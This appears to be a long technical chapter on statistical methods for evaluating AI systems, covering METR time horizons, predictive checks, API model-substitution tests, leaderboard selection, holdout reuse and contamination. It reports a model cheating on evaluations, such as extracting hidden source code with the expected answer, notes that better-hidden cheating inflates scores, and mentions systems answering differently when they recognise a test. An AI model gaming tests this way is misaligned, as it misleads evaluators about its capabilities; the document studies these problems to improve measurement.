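In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. A revision followed in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make the upper end of the curve less sensitive to modelling choices, but they are the hardest to time.

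### Forecasts and the 80% horizon

Many people use the time-horizon chart to predict when AI systems will manage tasks that take humans a month or more. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data tried four curves for the growth of ability over time: one steady, two accelerating and one that levels off. Steady growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. All four fitted almost equally well, with expected log predictive densities (ELPD) that differed by at most about 6 points and a Brier score of 0.067 each. But the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three all reached it eventually, at different dates.

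The scores are so close because the reanalysis also estimated a separate ability for each system. Once a system has many results in the data, the growth curve adds almost nothing to the prediction of another of its attempts. Holding out the newest systems and predicting their abilities from older ones could distinguish the curves. METR staff suggested that data going back to 2019 would count against some of the curves, but when the reanalysis included older systems, the ELPD values differed by only about 3 points.

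The reanalysis also led to an exchange with METR staff about two meanings of the 80% horizon. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the task length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose a system's chances on three equally common kinds of one-hour task are 98%, 80% and 20%. Its chance on the typical task is 80%, so its typical horizon is one hour, but its average chance is 66%, so its marginal horizon is shorter. For one leading system from late 2025, the reanalysis estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

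The reanalysis first described METR's figure as roughly typical. METR staff replied that it was closer to marginal, because the curve is fitted to all attempts at tasks of a given length, both easy and hard. The critic agreed that the figure was not the typical one, but doubted that a model could give the marginal one without explicitly averaging over differences in difficulty. The staff answered that a model that leaves out these differences absorbs them into a shallower slope.

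Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon from average success at each task length, which supports METR's view of what the curve is meant to estimate. The 42-minute figure may still be inaccurate, because it depends on the slope, which failures on easy tasks distort. A statistician working with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, which would make its marginal horizons too short.

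### When the marks themselves are in dispute

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was no longer clear which attempts had succeeded. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public system that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

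| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

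No check of fit can choose between these rules. Each rule produces a different set of marks, and a check tests only whether the evaluation model describes the marks it receives. The logistic curve could fit all three sets well, or none of them. The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is about what the system can do without cheating, an attempt in which it cheated provides no direct evidence. Counting that attempt as a failure assumes that an honest attempt would have failed, and counting it as a success assumes that an honest attempt would have succeeded.

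METR's usual rule also depends on detecting cheating. AI systems and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which people then review, but any cheating this process misses counts as a success under all three rules. If two systems cheat equally often, the one that hides it better will therefore usually get the longer horizon.

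## Checking a learned system's own predictions

METR's curve describes a system's results, but many learned systems are themselves statistical models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and therefore to every possible answer. An evaluator can check such a system the same way as an evaluation model, by comparing the data it generates with real data.

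A posterior predictive check is difficult to apply to a language model because the check starts by drawing a parameter value θ from the posterior. The model has billions of weights, but no θ for the task at hand that an evaluator could draw.

### Letting the system complete the dataset

*In-context learning* means that a system picks up a task from the prompt while its weights stay the same. For example, the prompt might contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the system has to label a new one. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, propose a way to check whether a system suits such a task. They assume that the system acts as if it had a posterior over possible tasks, with the task in the role of θ. A long dataset generated under one task contains almost all the information about that task, so it can stand in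 for a draw of θ.

The check works as follows:

1. Put n real examples, xⁿ, in the prompt.
2. Let the system generate another example (a review and its label), add it to the prompt, and continue until there are N examples. Call this completed dataset x^N.
3. With x^N in the prompt, let the system generate n new examples, x_rep, independently of each other.
4. Compute the test statistic T for x_rep and for real examples held out from the prompt, x_test.
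5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 M times.

The *generative predictive p-value* is the share of repetitions in which T(x_rep, x^N) ≥ T(x_test, x^N). The statistic T is the average negative log probability per token, which is high when the system assigns the examples low probability. A small p-value therefore means that the system assigns lower probability per token to the real examples than to most of the examples it generates. Jesson and colleagues prove that, for a Bayesian system and an infinitely long completion, this p-value equals that of an ordinary predictive check on the same held-out data.

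A version that takes less compute skips the completion and generates x_rep directly from the n real examples. The two versions can give different results when the system is uncertain about the task. In an illustration adapted from the paper, two systems both predict a number with a standard normal distribution. In the first, the centre is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, but values vary around it with a standard deviation of only 0.01. In the second, the centre is fixed at 0 and values vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the held-out value is 0.5, the version without the completion gives p = 0.62 for both systems, because their overall predictions are the same. With the completion, p is still about 0.62 for the second system but only about 0.006 for the first, because most of the first system's possible centres are far from 0.5.

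A small p-value can mean that the prompt has too few examples rather than that the system is misspecified, because the first system's uncertainty may be justified. Jesson and colleagues consider this an advantage, since users then know not to rely on the answer yet. But it also makes the p-value invalid in the sense used here.

They tested whether the check could separate tasks that suit a system from tasks that don't.

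| Data | System | Suitable tasks | Unsuitable tasks | Real examples in prompt | Generated examples | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers | Small model trained for the purpose | Functions like those in training | Functions of another kind | 2–200 | 200 | 40 |
| Text | Llama-2 7B | Film reviews, news topics | Matching medical questions, textual entailment | 4–64 | 10 | 20 |
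| Small grey images | Small model trained for the purpose | House numbers | Handwritten digits, photographs of objects | 2–8 | 8 | 100 |

On text, the version with the completion was more than 50% accurate at every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.5. The version without it, which takes less compute, generally was too, except with few examples and a strict cutoff. On images, both versions were more than two thirds accurate. Both thresholds are low, and on images a check that rejected everything would presumably score two thirds, because two of the three collections are unsuitable. With 20 repetitions, the p-value moves in steps of 0.05, so the cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.05 are equivalent.

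The statistic limits what these results can establish because it averages over every token of an example. In a labelled film review, nearly all the tokens belong to the review rather than the label, so the p-value mostly reflects how well the system predicts the wording of reviews. A system that imitates medical questions perfectly but guesses whether two of them match could pass the check. The text collections were also public before Llama-2 appeared, so examples held out from the prompt may still have been in its training data.

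### Does the system update like a Bayesian?

The method assumes that the system treats examples as at least approximately exchangeable, meaning that their order has little or no effect on its predictions. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that such a system behaves as if it had a prior over tasks and updated it by Bayes' rule. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that it treats examples as exchangeable.

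An evaluator can test whether a system's predictions are consistent with Bayesian updating. Suppose the system gives a review a 70% chance of being positive. That chance may rise or fall after the system adds an example it generated, but under Bayesian updating it must still *average* 70% over the examples the system might have generated. (A sequence with this property is called a martingale.) If the average drifts to 75%, the completions are moving towards tasks that the real examples don't support, and they can't be used as posterior draws.

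Jesson and colleagues assume approximate exchangeability, and their evidence for it is mixed. They trained a small system on data from a known Bayesian regression model, for which they could compute the exact p-value. The system's p-values came closer to the exact ones as the completion grew from 2 examples to 100. But they had trained this system specifically for the task that the check requires.

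The results for Gemma-2 9B, a general-purpose language model, are less encouraging. At every cutoff, the version with the completion often rejected film reviews, even though Gemma-2 handles them well. The version without the completion, which takes less compute, was much more accurate. With Llama-2, however, the version with the completion was generally better at a 5% cutoff. Drifting completions would explain the false alarms on Gemma-2, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

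Before using the completion, an evaluator should therefore shuffle the examples in the prompt to see whether the predictions change, and track the average prediction as the system adds examples. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and Gemma-2 from 2024, so evaluators need to measure the check's accuracy again on current systems.

### Passing with the wrong prior

Other generative systems have an explicit prior. A *latent variable model* draws a hidden variable z from a prior, usually a normal distribution, and then generates an observation x from z. In a *variational autoencoder*, one neural network (the encoder) estimates which z could have produced a given x, and another (the decoder) turns z back into data. Draws from the prior often produce unrealistic data, so many developers fit the model with a simple prior, then encode real observations and generate new data by drawing z from the encoded values.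 The distribution of these encoded values is the *aggregated posterior*.

*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) adapts the holdout predictive check to this practice. The analyst splits the data into three parts and fits the model to the first. To generate an observation, the analyst picks a random member of the second part, draws a z that could have produced it, and generates a new x from that z. The analyst generates as many observations as the third part contains, compares the test statistic on the generated set with its value on the third part, and repeats the simulation to get a p-value.

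The main simulation used 500 datasets, each with 5,000 observations for fitting, 5,000 for the aggregated posterior and 1,000 held out. Each observation had ten measurements that depended on two hidden variables. The model's prior centred both hidden variables on 0, but the true values formed two clusters, with 70% around (3, 3) and 30% around (−1, −1). The test statistic was the overall mean. Draws from the prior almost always failed the check, whereas the p-values for the aggregated posterior were approximately uniform.

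The check passes a model with the wrong prior because the prior has little influence when observations are precise. In a simpler invented case, x is z plus noise, the prior for z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true z has mean 3 and variance 1. If the noise has variance v, encoding pulls each observation towards 0 by multiplying it by 1/(1 + v). With v = 0.01, the generated data average 2.97 instead of 3. A check on 100 held-out observations, whose mean has a standard error of 0.1, will rarely detect that shortfall, though a check on 100,000 would. With v = 1, the generated data average 1.5 and the model fails the check.

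A pass is the right verdict on the claim that the two-stage procedure produces realistic data. The prior doesn't matter to that claim, because the procedure never draws from it. But the pass is misleading if someone wants to interpret the hidden variables. In an item response model, for example, resampling the estimated abilities of tested systems might reproduce a realistic table of scores without supporting the assumption that abilities are normally distributed.

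Dutta and Moran also tested variational autoencoders. On simulated data with very heavy tails, the p-values over 200 trials clustered near 0 and 1 instead of being uniform, though the autoencoders often passed and did about as well as those with more elaborate priors. On daily stock-index returns and images of handwritten digits, the p-values were consistent with uniformity. For the returns and images, they formed the three sets by resampling the observed data with replacement. If all three came from one pool, the same image could appear in both the fitting and held-out sets, which would favour a model that had memorised it.

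### Two-sample tests

Each of these checks computes one chosen statistic. A *two-sample test* asks more generally whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) relies on a kernel k(x, x′), a function that scores how similar two items are. For distributions P and Q,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. If P and Q are the same, items are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the three terms cancel. If one system answers "yes" 70% of the time and another 50%, and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. To get a p-value, the analyst can pool the two samples, shuffle them into new pairs of samples many times, and count how often the shuffled discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

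The kernel plays the role of the test statistic. Exact matching can in principle detect any difference, but two long answers are almost never identical, so it has little power in small samples. The *Hamming kernel* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It needs far fewer samples, but the discrepancy depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose one system answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another chooses "yes" or "no" independently for each word, also with equal probability. In both systems, each word is "yes" half the time, so the discrepancy is zero and no sample size would reveal the difference.

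In a *classifier two-sample test*, a classifier learns to distinguish real items from generated ones. The analyst trains it on some labeled items and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the distributions differ. Dax, Heimel and Louppe explain in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) that the best possible statistic for telling two distributions apart is the ratio of their probabilities, which a good classifier approximates. They add that classifiers often detect features that generative networks miss. A model may pass only because the classifier was too weak or had too little data.

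### Which system is the service running?

An evaluator can also use a two-sample test to check whether the system behind a provider's API (an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers) matches the weights that the developer released. The provider might have *quantized* the system (stored its weights at lower precision to save money), fine-tuned it or added a watermark. In the test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the evaluator sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy, then computes the MMD between the answers, comparing only answers to the same prompt.

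The experiments measured power with 25 short Wikipedia passages, which the system had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test with the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% against various quantization and watermarking methods. It was much weaker against 16-bit weights, the mildest of the changes. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code. When one language model had replaced another, the power was 100%, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

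Gao and colleagues set the cutoff by repeatedly comparing the trusted copy with itself, so that the false-positive rate would be 5%. That rate holds for a real service only if an honest provider would use the same decoding settings as the trusted copy. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 combinations of a provider and a Llama system, at less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. They would have expected one or two flags if every service had been faithful.

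*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported lower power for the same test. For smaller quantized systems, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than random flagging. The paper used shuffling to get p-values, which can reduce power somewhat, but Gao and colleagues had found the same trends with either method. Differences in the systems and types of quantization are a more likely reason for the disagreement. An evaluator with the released weights can find out whether the test detects quantization in a particular system by quantizing a copy and measuring the power before the audit.

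Cai and colleagues also trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish the answers of four systems from those of their quantized versions, with 10,000 training texts per version, but the classifiers did no better. Their 32 accuracies ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%. With 2,000 test texts, random guessing exceeds 51.8% about 5% of the time, so none of these results is significantly better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy with the same method when the texts came from different language models.

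Occasional substitution is harder to detect than constant substitution. If a busy provider sends a fifth of all requests to a cheaper system, the difference between the average features of the two samples shrinks to a fifth of its size under constant substitution. MMD² shrinks to a twenty-fifth because it is a squared distance. A provider that recognises test prompts can also use the genuine system for those prompts alone.

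The MMD needs only text, but access to the trusted copy's token probabilities can help. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that requires these probabilities. It takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the API's answer among them by the probability the trusted copy gives each one. If the two systems are the same, the ranks are uniform, much like the leave-one-out values in an earlier section.

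### Finding the faulty part

A failure on one of these tests, like any small p-value, doesn't identify the faulty part. For the aggregated posterior, Dutta and Moran split the gap between the real and the generated mean of the statistic into four parts:

total error = misspecification + variational error + estimation error + aggregation error.

Variational error arises because the encoder only approximates the true posterior. Estimation error arises because the training set is finite, and aggregation error arises because the second part of the data is also finite. The check responds to the sum of these errors, so errors in opposite directions can cancel and let the system pass.

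Swapping one component at a time can narrow down the cause of a failed check. In the stock-market experiment, resampling the encoded values directly gave uniform p-values, but sampling from a diffusion model fitted to those values did not. Both versions used the same autoencoder, so the fault probably lay in the diffusion model, which Dutta and Moran suspect smoothed the distribution too much. If an API test fails, an evaluator could similarly apply each suspected change to the trusted copy and see which version matches the API's answers.

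*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares the ordinary posterior with a second distribution over θ, chosen so that a mixture of parameter values predicts the data well. As data accumulate, both distributions narrow to the same value if the model is right, but the second usually stays spread out if the model is wrong. For the 50 tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a mixture fitted to the passes per task should put its weight near those two values, which would show the analyst that the single-probability model misses the variation in success rates between tasks.

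### When deployment data differ

A held-out check can support claims only about the distribution the held-out data came from. For instance, Dutta and Moran's guarantees assume that all three parts of the data come from one distribution. *Distribution shift* means that the deployment data come from a different distribution.

In an invented example, a system answers questions about documents and always reports an 80% chance of being right. This is correct for short documents, but on long ones it is right only 40% of the time. If 2% of 500 held-out questions concern long documents, the expected success rate is 79.2%. This is less than half a standard error below the reported 80%, so a check on the overall rate will usually pass. If half of the questions in deployment concern long documents, the success rate falls to 60%.

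A better statistic could have flagged the problem here. The held-out data include ten questions about long documents, of which the system would typically get four right. If its stated probability were correct, it would get four or fewer right only 0.6% of the time. But if the held-out data had included no questions about long documents, no statistic computed from them could have revealed the problem.

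An evaluator can detect some shifts before knowing any right answers by running a two-sample test on the inputs from the evaluation and from deployment. This test would reveal the longer documents, but not a change in the right answers to the same questions, such as when a new law makes old legal advice wrong. Detecting that kind of change requires fresh, marked examples from deployment.

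## When held-out data have leaked, been reused or been reported selectively

A held-out score can mislead even when the questions in deployment are like those in the benchmark. The developer may have published the best of many scores, tuned the system against the same items for months, or trained it on the answers. The evaluation model can pass a check of fit in all these cases, because the check tests whether it describes the marks, not whether the marks still indicate how the system would do on new items.

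### The best of 20 variants

Suppose a developer builds 20 variants of a system, each with a true success rate of 60%, tests them all on 500 items and publishes only the highest score. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 64%, four points too high. Its 95% interval will lie entirely above the true rate about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40.

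The winner's marks don't reveal the selection, because a system with a 64% success rate would also be expected to get 320 of 500 answers right. Splitting the items afterwards doesn't help, since the winner was lucky on both halves and averages 64% on each. If the developer instead picks the winner on one half and scores it on the other, the expected score is 60%.

The excess is smaller if the variants tend to miss the same items, falling to about 2.9 points when their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Real variants also differ in quality. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, equal to the sampling error, the best of 20 independent scores will be about 5.8 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect a higher true success rate.

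### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a strength score β for each system. Under the model, system i beats system j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Some developers could test variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

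To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere system. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other systems ranked between them. Each score had an error margin of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise. If these are 95% margins, the best score among 27 identical copies would be, on average, a little over 20 points above the system's true score.

Variants that really differ give the developer more to choose from. Two versions of a larger system scored 1097 and 1059. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants of unequal strength, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

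LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected the larger figure, objecting in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. According to the news site The Decoder, LMArena also disputed that testing several variants automatically gives an advantage, and stressed that only the publicly released version enters the rankings. If the published score uses only votes cast after the release, the part of the winner's lead that came from luck disappears, but the developer still learns which variant voters prefer. The blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped over developers' ability to try dozens of variants and hide the scores of all but one.

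Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many of these variants each developer can test at once. Readers could then allow for the number of attempts without having to trust the developers, though they would have to trust LMArena to record every submission.

### What disclosure reveals about a private search

Usually nobody outside the company sees the discarded variants. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines what an auditor could learn without seeing them. Its experiments used models that predict outcomes such as loan repayment from tables of data. The paper distinguishes *soft manipulation*, where a developer trains many plausible models and keeps the one with the most convenient predictions, from *hard manipulation*, where the developer edits a trained model's parameters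 directly. The table shows which kind an auditor could identify, assuming that developers may describe their work vaguely but don't fabricate documents.

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Selection among many models |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus the ability to query the model | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus training data and code | Identified | Missed |
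| The above, plus a pre-registered plan for the search | Identified | Identified |

An auditor can't detect selection from the training data and code, because rerunning the code produces the chosen model, with no sign of the other candidates.

Chou and colleagues trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four datasets. They then took the models whose Brier scores were within 1% of a reference model's and counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. They repeated the count with further requirements on accuracy, calibration and fairness.

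| Dataset | People tested | Reversible, Brier score only | Reversible, all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest of defendants | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Reversing each person's decision may require a different model, so no single model could reverse them all. Searching among models can also shift a single headline number. In a study of California wildfires, the estimated share of the risk of extreme fire growth due to climate change was 32% under the reference model, but ranged from −11% to 48% under other models with nearly the same Brier score. Among models that met all the requirements, the range narrowed to between 1% and 32%. METR's alternative curves for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that evaluation models leave similar room for choice.

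In pre-registration, the developer commits in advance to the models it will train and the rule for choosing one, so an auditor can check that the disclosed model is the one the plan produces. Someone independent has to date the plan, or the developer could run the search first and register the winning model's recipe afterwards. Pre-registration doesn't correct the score. In the earlier example, a registered plan to publish the best of 20 still gives 64%, but readers know there were 20 attempts and can ask for a test on new items.

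Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes models. Every sector they covered requires documentation, but none requires pre-registration. They recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court. For deployed models that change often, they suggest keeping dated versions, so that a developer can't answer a complaint with a newly chosen model. Their experiments did not include language models, and an auditor would rarely have the training data for one or the means to retrain it.

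### Testing again and again on the same items

In the example of 20 variants, the developer built them all before seeing any scores. Reusing held-out data does more harm when each attempt depends on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who predicts labels from 10,000 variables. The labels were random, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, and kept only variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these variables was right on 63% of the held-out examples and about 50% of fresh ones. The standard error was half a percentage point, so the usual error bar would not have revealed the problem.

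Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address this problem for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on hidden labels. With an ordinary leaderboard, a participant who exploits this feedback can push the error of the published score up in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden labels. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reveals less:

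1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If it is lower than the participant's best published error rate by more than a margin η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With η = 0.01, the published error rate can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. This leaves relatively few possible sequences of feedback, so Blum and Hardt can bound the chance that any of them leads to a misleading score. They prove that, with a suitable η, the published best score is very likely to be within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, even if the participant uses a dishonest strategy.

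For 20 submissions and 500 items, however, this expression is 0.26 before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee is useless for a benchmark of that size. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if participants fix all their submissions in advance. The Ladder can slow the growth of the error, but the best of 20 scores can still be inflated by chance.

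A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If the two submissions differ in correctness on 100 of 500 items, with about as many gains as losses, the new one must score about two percentage points higher. In a simulated attack on 4,000 random labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores far better than chance, while the scores from this version were only slightly biased.

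There is much less evidence of how much reuse inflates scores in practice. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. If the teams had overfitted the public leaderboard, their scores there would have been better than on the separate data used for the final ranking. The top 50 submissions generally scored slightly worse on the public leaderboard, and the differences were no larger than random splits of the data would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to look for clear improvements in effect follow the Ladder's rule. But the final ranking used hidden data, so the teams had little reason to overfit the public score. An AI developer that advertises its public score has more reason to overfit it.

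The Ladder also relies on the organizer knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt offer a more conservative version that keeps one Ladder for each rank instead of each participant, so extra accounts bring no benefit.

### The reusable holdout

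Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, applies to more than leaderboards. The analyst has a training set and can ask for any average of values between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on a hidden holdout set. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

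The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probabilities of the answers, so an analyst can't learn enough about particular items to tune a system to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number on which the analyst overfits can grow only about quadratically. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes this quadratic limit.

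As with the Ladder, the proof needs far more data than most evaluations have. For 100 questions, a tolerance of five points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one, its constants require more than five million held-out items. In the simulation with random labels, Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still reported accuracies within about four points of the true 50%.

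An AI evaluator could use a public set of items in place of the training set and a secret set as the holdout. Both this method and the Ladder require trust in whoever keeps the secret data and runs the algorithm, but not in the developer. However, the items are hard to keep secret when the evaluator tests a system through its developer's API, because every test sends them to the developer. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their own systems can collect all the Arena prompts sent to them. A developer can use such prompts to raise a system's score on a similar test, even without the exact test items. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a system's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

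### Has the system seen the published file?

A developer can search its training data for test items and report what it finds. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) object that such searches can fail because of software bugs, often cover only selected benchmarks, and require trust in the developer. They propose a test that needs only the probabilities the system assigns to text.

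It relies on the order of the items in the published file. A system that trained on the file may have memorised this order, and then finds it more probable than a shuffled one. The evaluator computes the probability of the whole file in the published order and in m random orders, and reports

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled orders is more probable than the published one, p = 0.01. The p-value is valid if the items are exchangeable and the system is independent of the file. The published order is then just another random order, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. This holds however the system works, so the evaluator doesn't need to know its design.

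A very small p-value would require an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into about 50 blocks, shuffle within each, and use a t-test to check whether the model assigns the published order a higher probability than the average shuffled order. This version is valid only in large samples, but it can produce tiny p-values with little computation.

They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The block test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, and 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48 for the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the test began to detect some sets when they appeared twice, though the threshold for detection was around four copies. The test found little evidence that eight public benchmarks had contaminated Llama 2, Mistral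 7B or two older systems. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same test at the 0.001 level and flagged every system it tested except the base version of Gemma. The contrast may arise because the study used different benchmarks and instruction-tuned systems, or because some files were not exchangeable. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps them together, even a system that has never seen it may assign a higher probability to the published order, because each question helps predict the next. The base version of Gemma passed, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Oren and colleagues guard against the problem by running the test on a system trained only on biomedical papers,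 which can't have seen the benchmarks. Benchmark developers could avoid it by shuffling their items before publication.

The test does not detect training on paraphrases, translations, or the source material from which the items were written. It is designed for accidental contamination, and a developer who deliberately trained on the items could avoid leaving a trace in their order. Detecting exposure also doesn't show that scores are inflated, because training on a file only once may have barely changed the results. If the weights are public, the evaluator can compute the probabilities without having to trust anyone else. Otherwise the provider has to supply them, and many don't.

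### New items and private items

Comparing a system's scores on published and freshly written items measures the inflation itself, including any from paraphrases, but the new items may also be harder. Suppose a system scores 70% on 500 published items and 60% on 500 new ones. An older system, trained before the benchmark appeared, scores 52% and 48%. The older system's four-point drop suggests that the new items are harder, which leaves six points that might come from exposure. But the standard error of this difference is about 4.4 points if the four scores are independent, so the result is compatible with no exposure. Even with enough items, the new ones may be harder for the older system for reasons that don't apply to the newer one.

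This comparison requires trusting the people who wrote the new items, but not the developer. Once the items are published, outsiders can inspect them, but developers can also train on them, so the evaluator will need another set next time.

Private test items stay useful longer than public ones, but readers have to trust whoever holds them. They also don't solve the problem of comparability, as METR found when it re-estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon without the public tasks.

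### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. Automated tests check whether a system's solution is correct. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the most capable models.

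OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 system did not solve consistently, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no system could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room for real progress.

The audit also found evidence of leakage. Every leading system that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written solution to at least some problems. This makes the faulty tests more harmful, because a system that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. Later gains may partly reflect memorization, although the audit doesn't show how many points memorization added. The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong system often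 failed, and not to the whole benchmark. Because the audit focused on failures, it also can't show how many tests accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented these faults and would have made them harder for outsiders to find. Readers of a score on secret items therefore have to trust the keeper to write sound items and mark them correctly, as well as to keep them secret.

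## Detecting altered answers: response patterns and protected audits

Even when the test items are sound and secret, the answers may not be reliable. The system may answer differently because it recognises a test, and the provider may change answers before the evaluator sees them. An evaluator can look for answers that an honest system would be unlikely to give, or run the evaluation so that nobody knows which answers to change.

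### How improbable is a pattern of answers?

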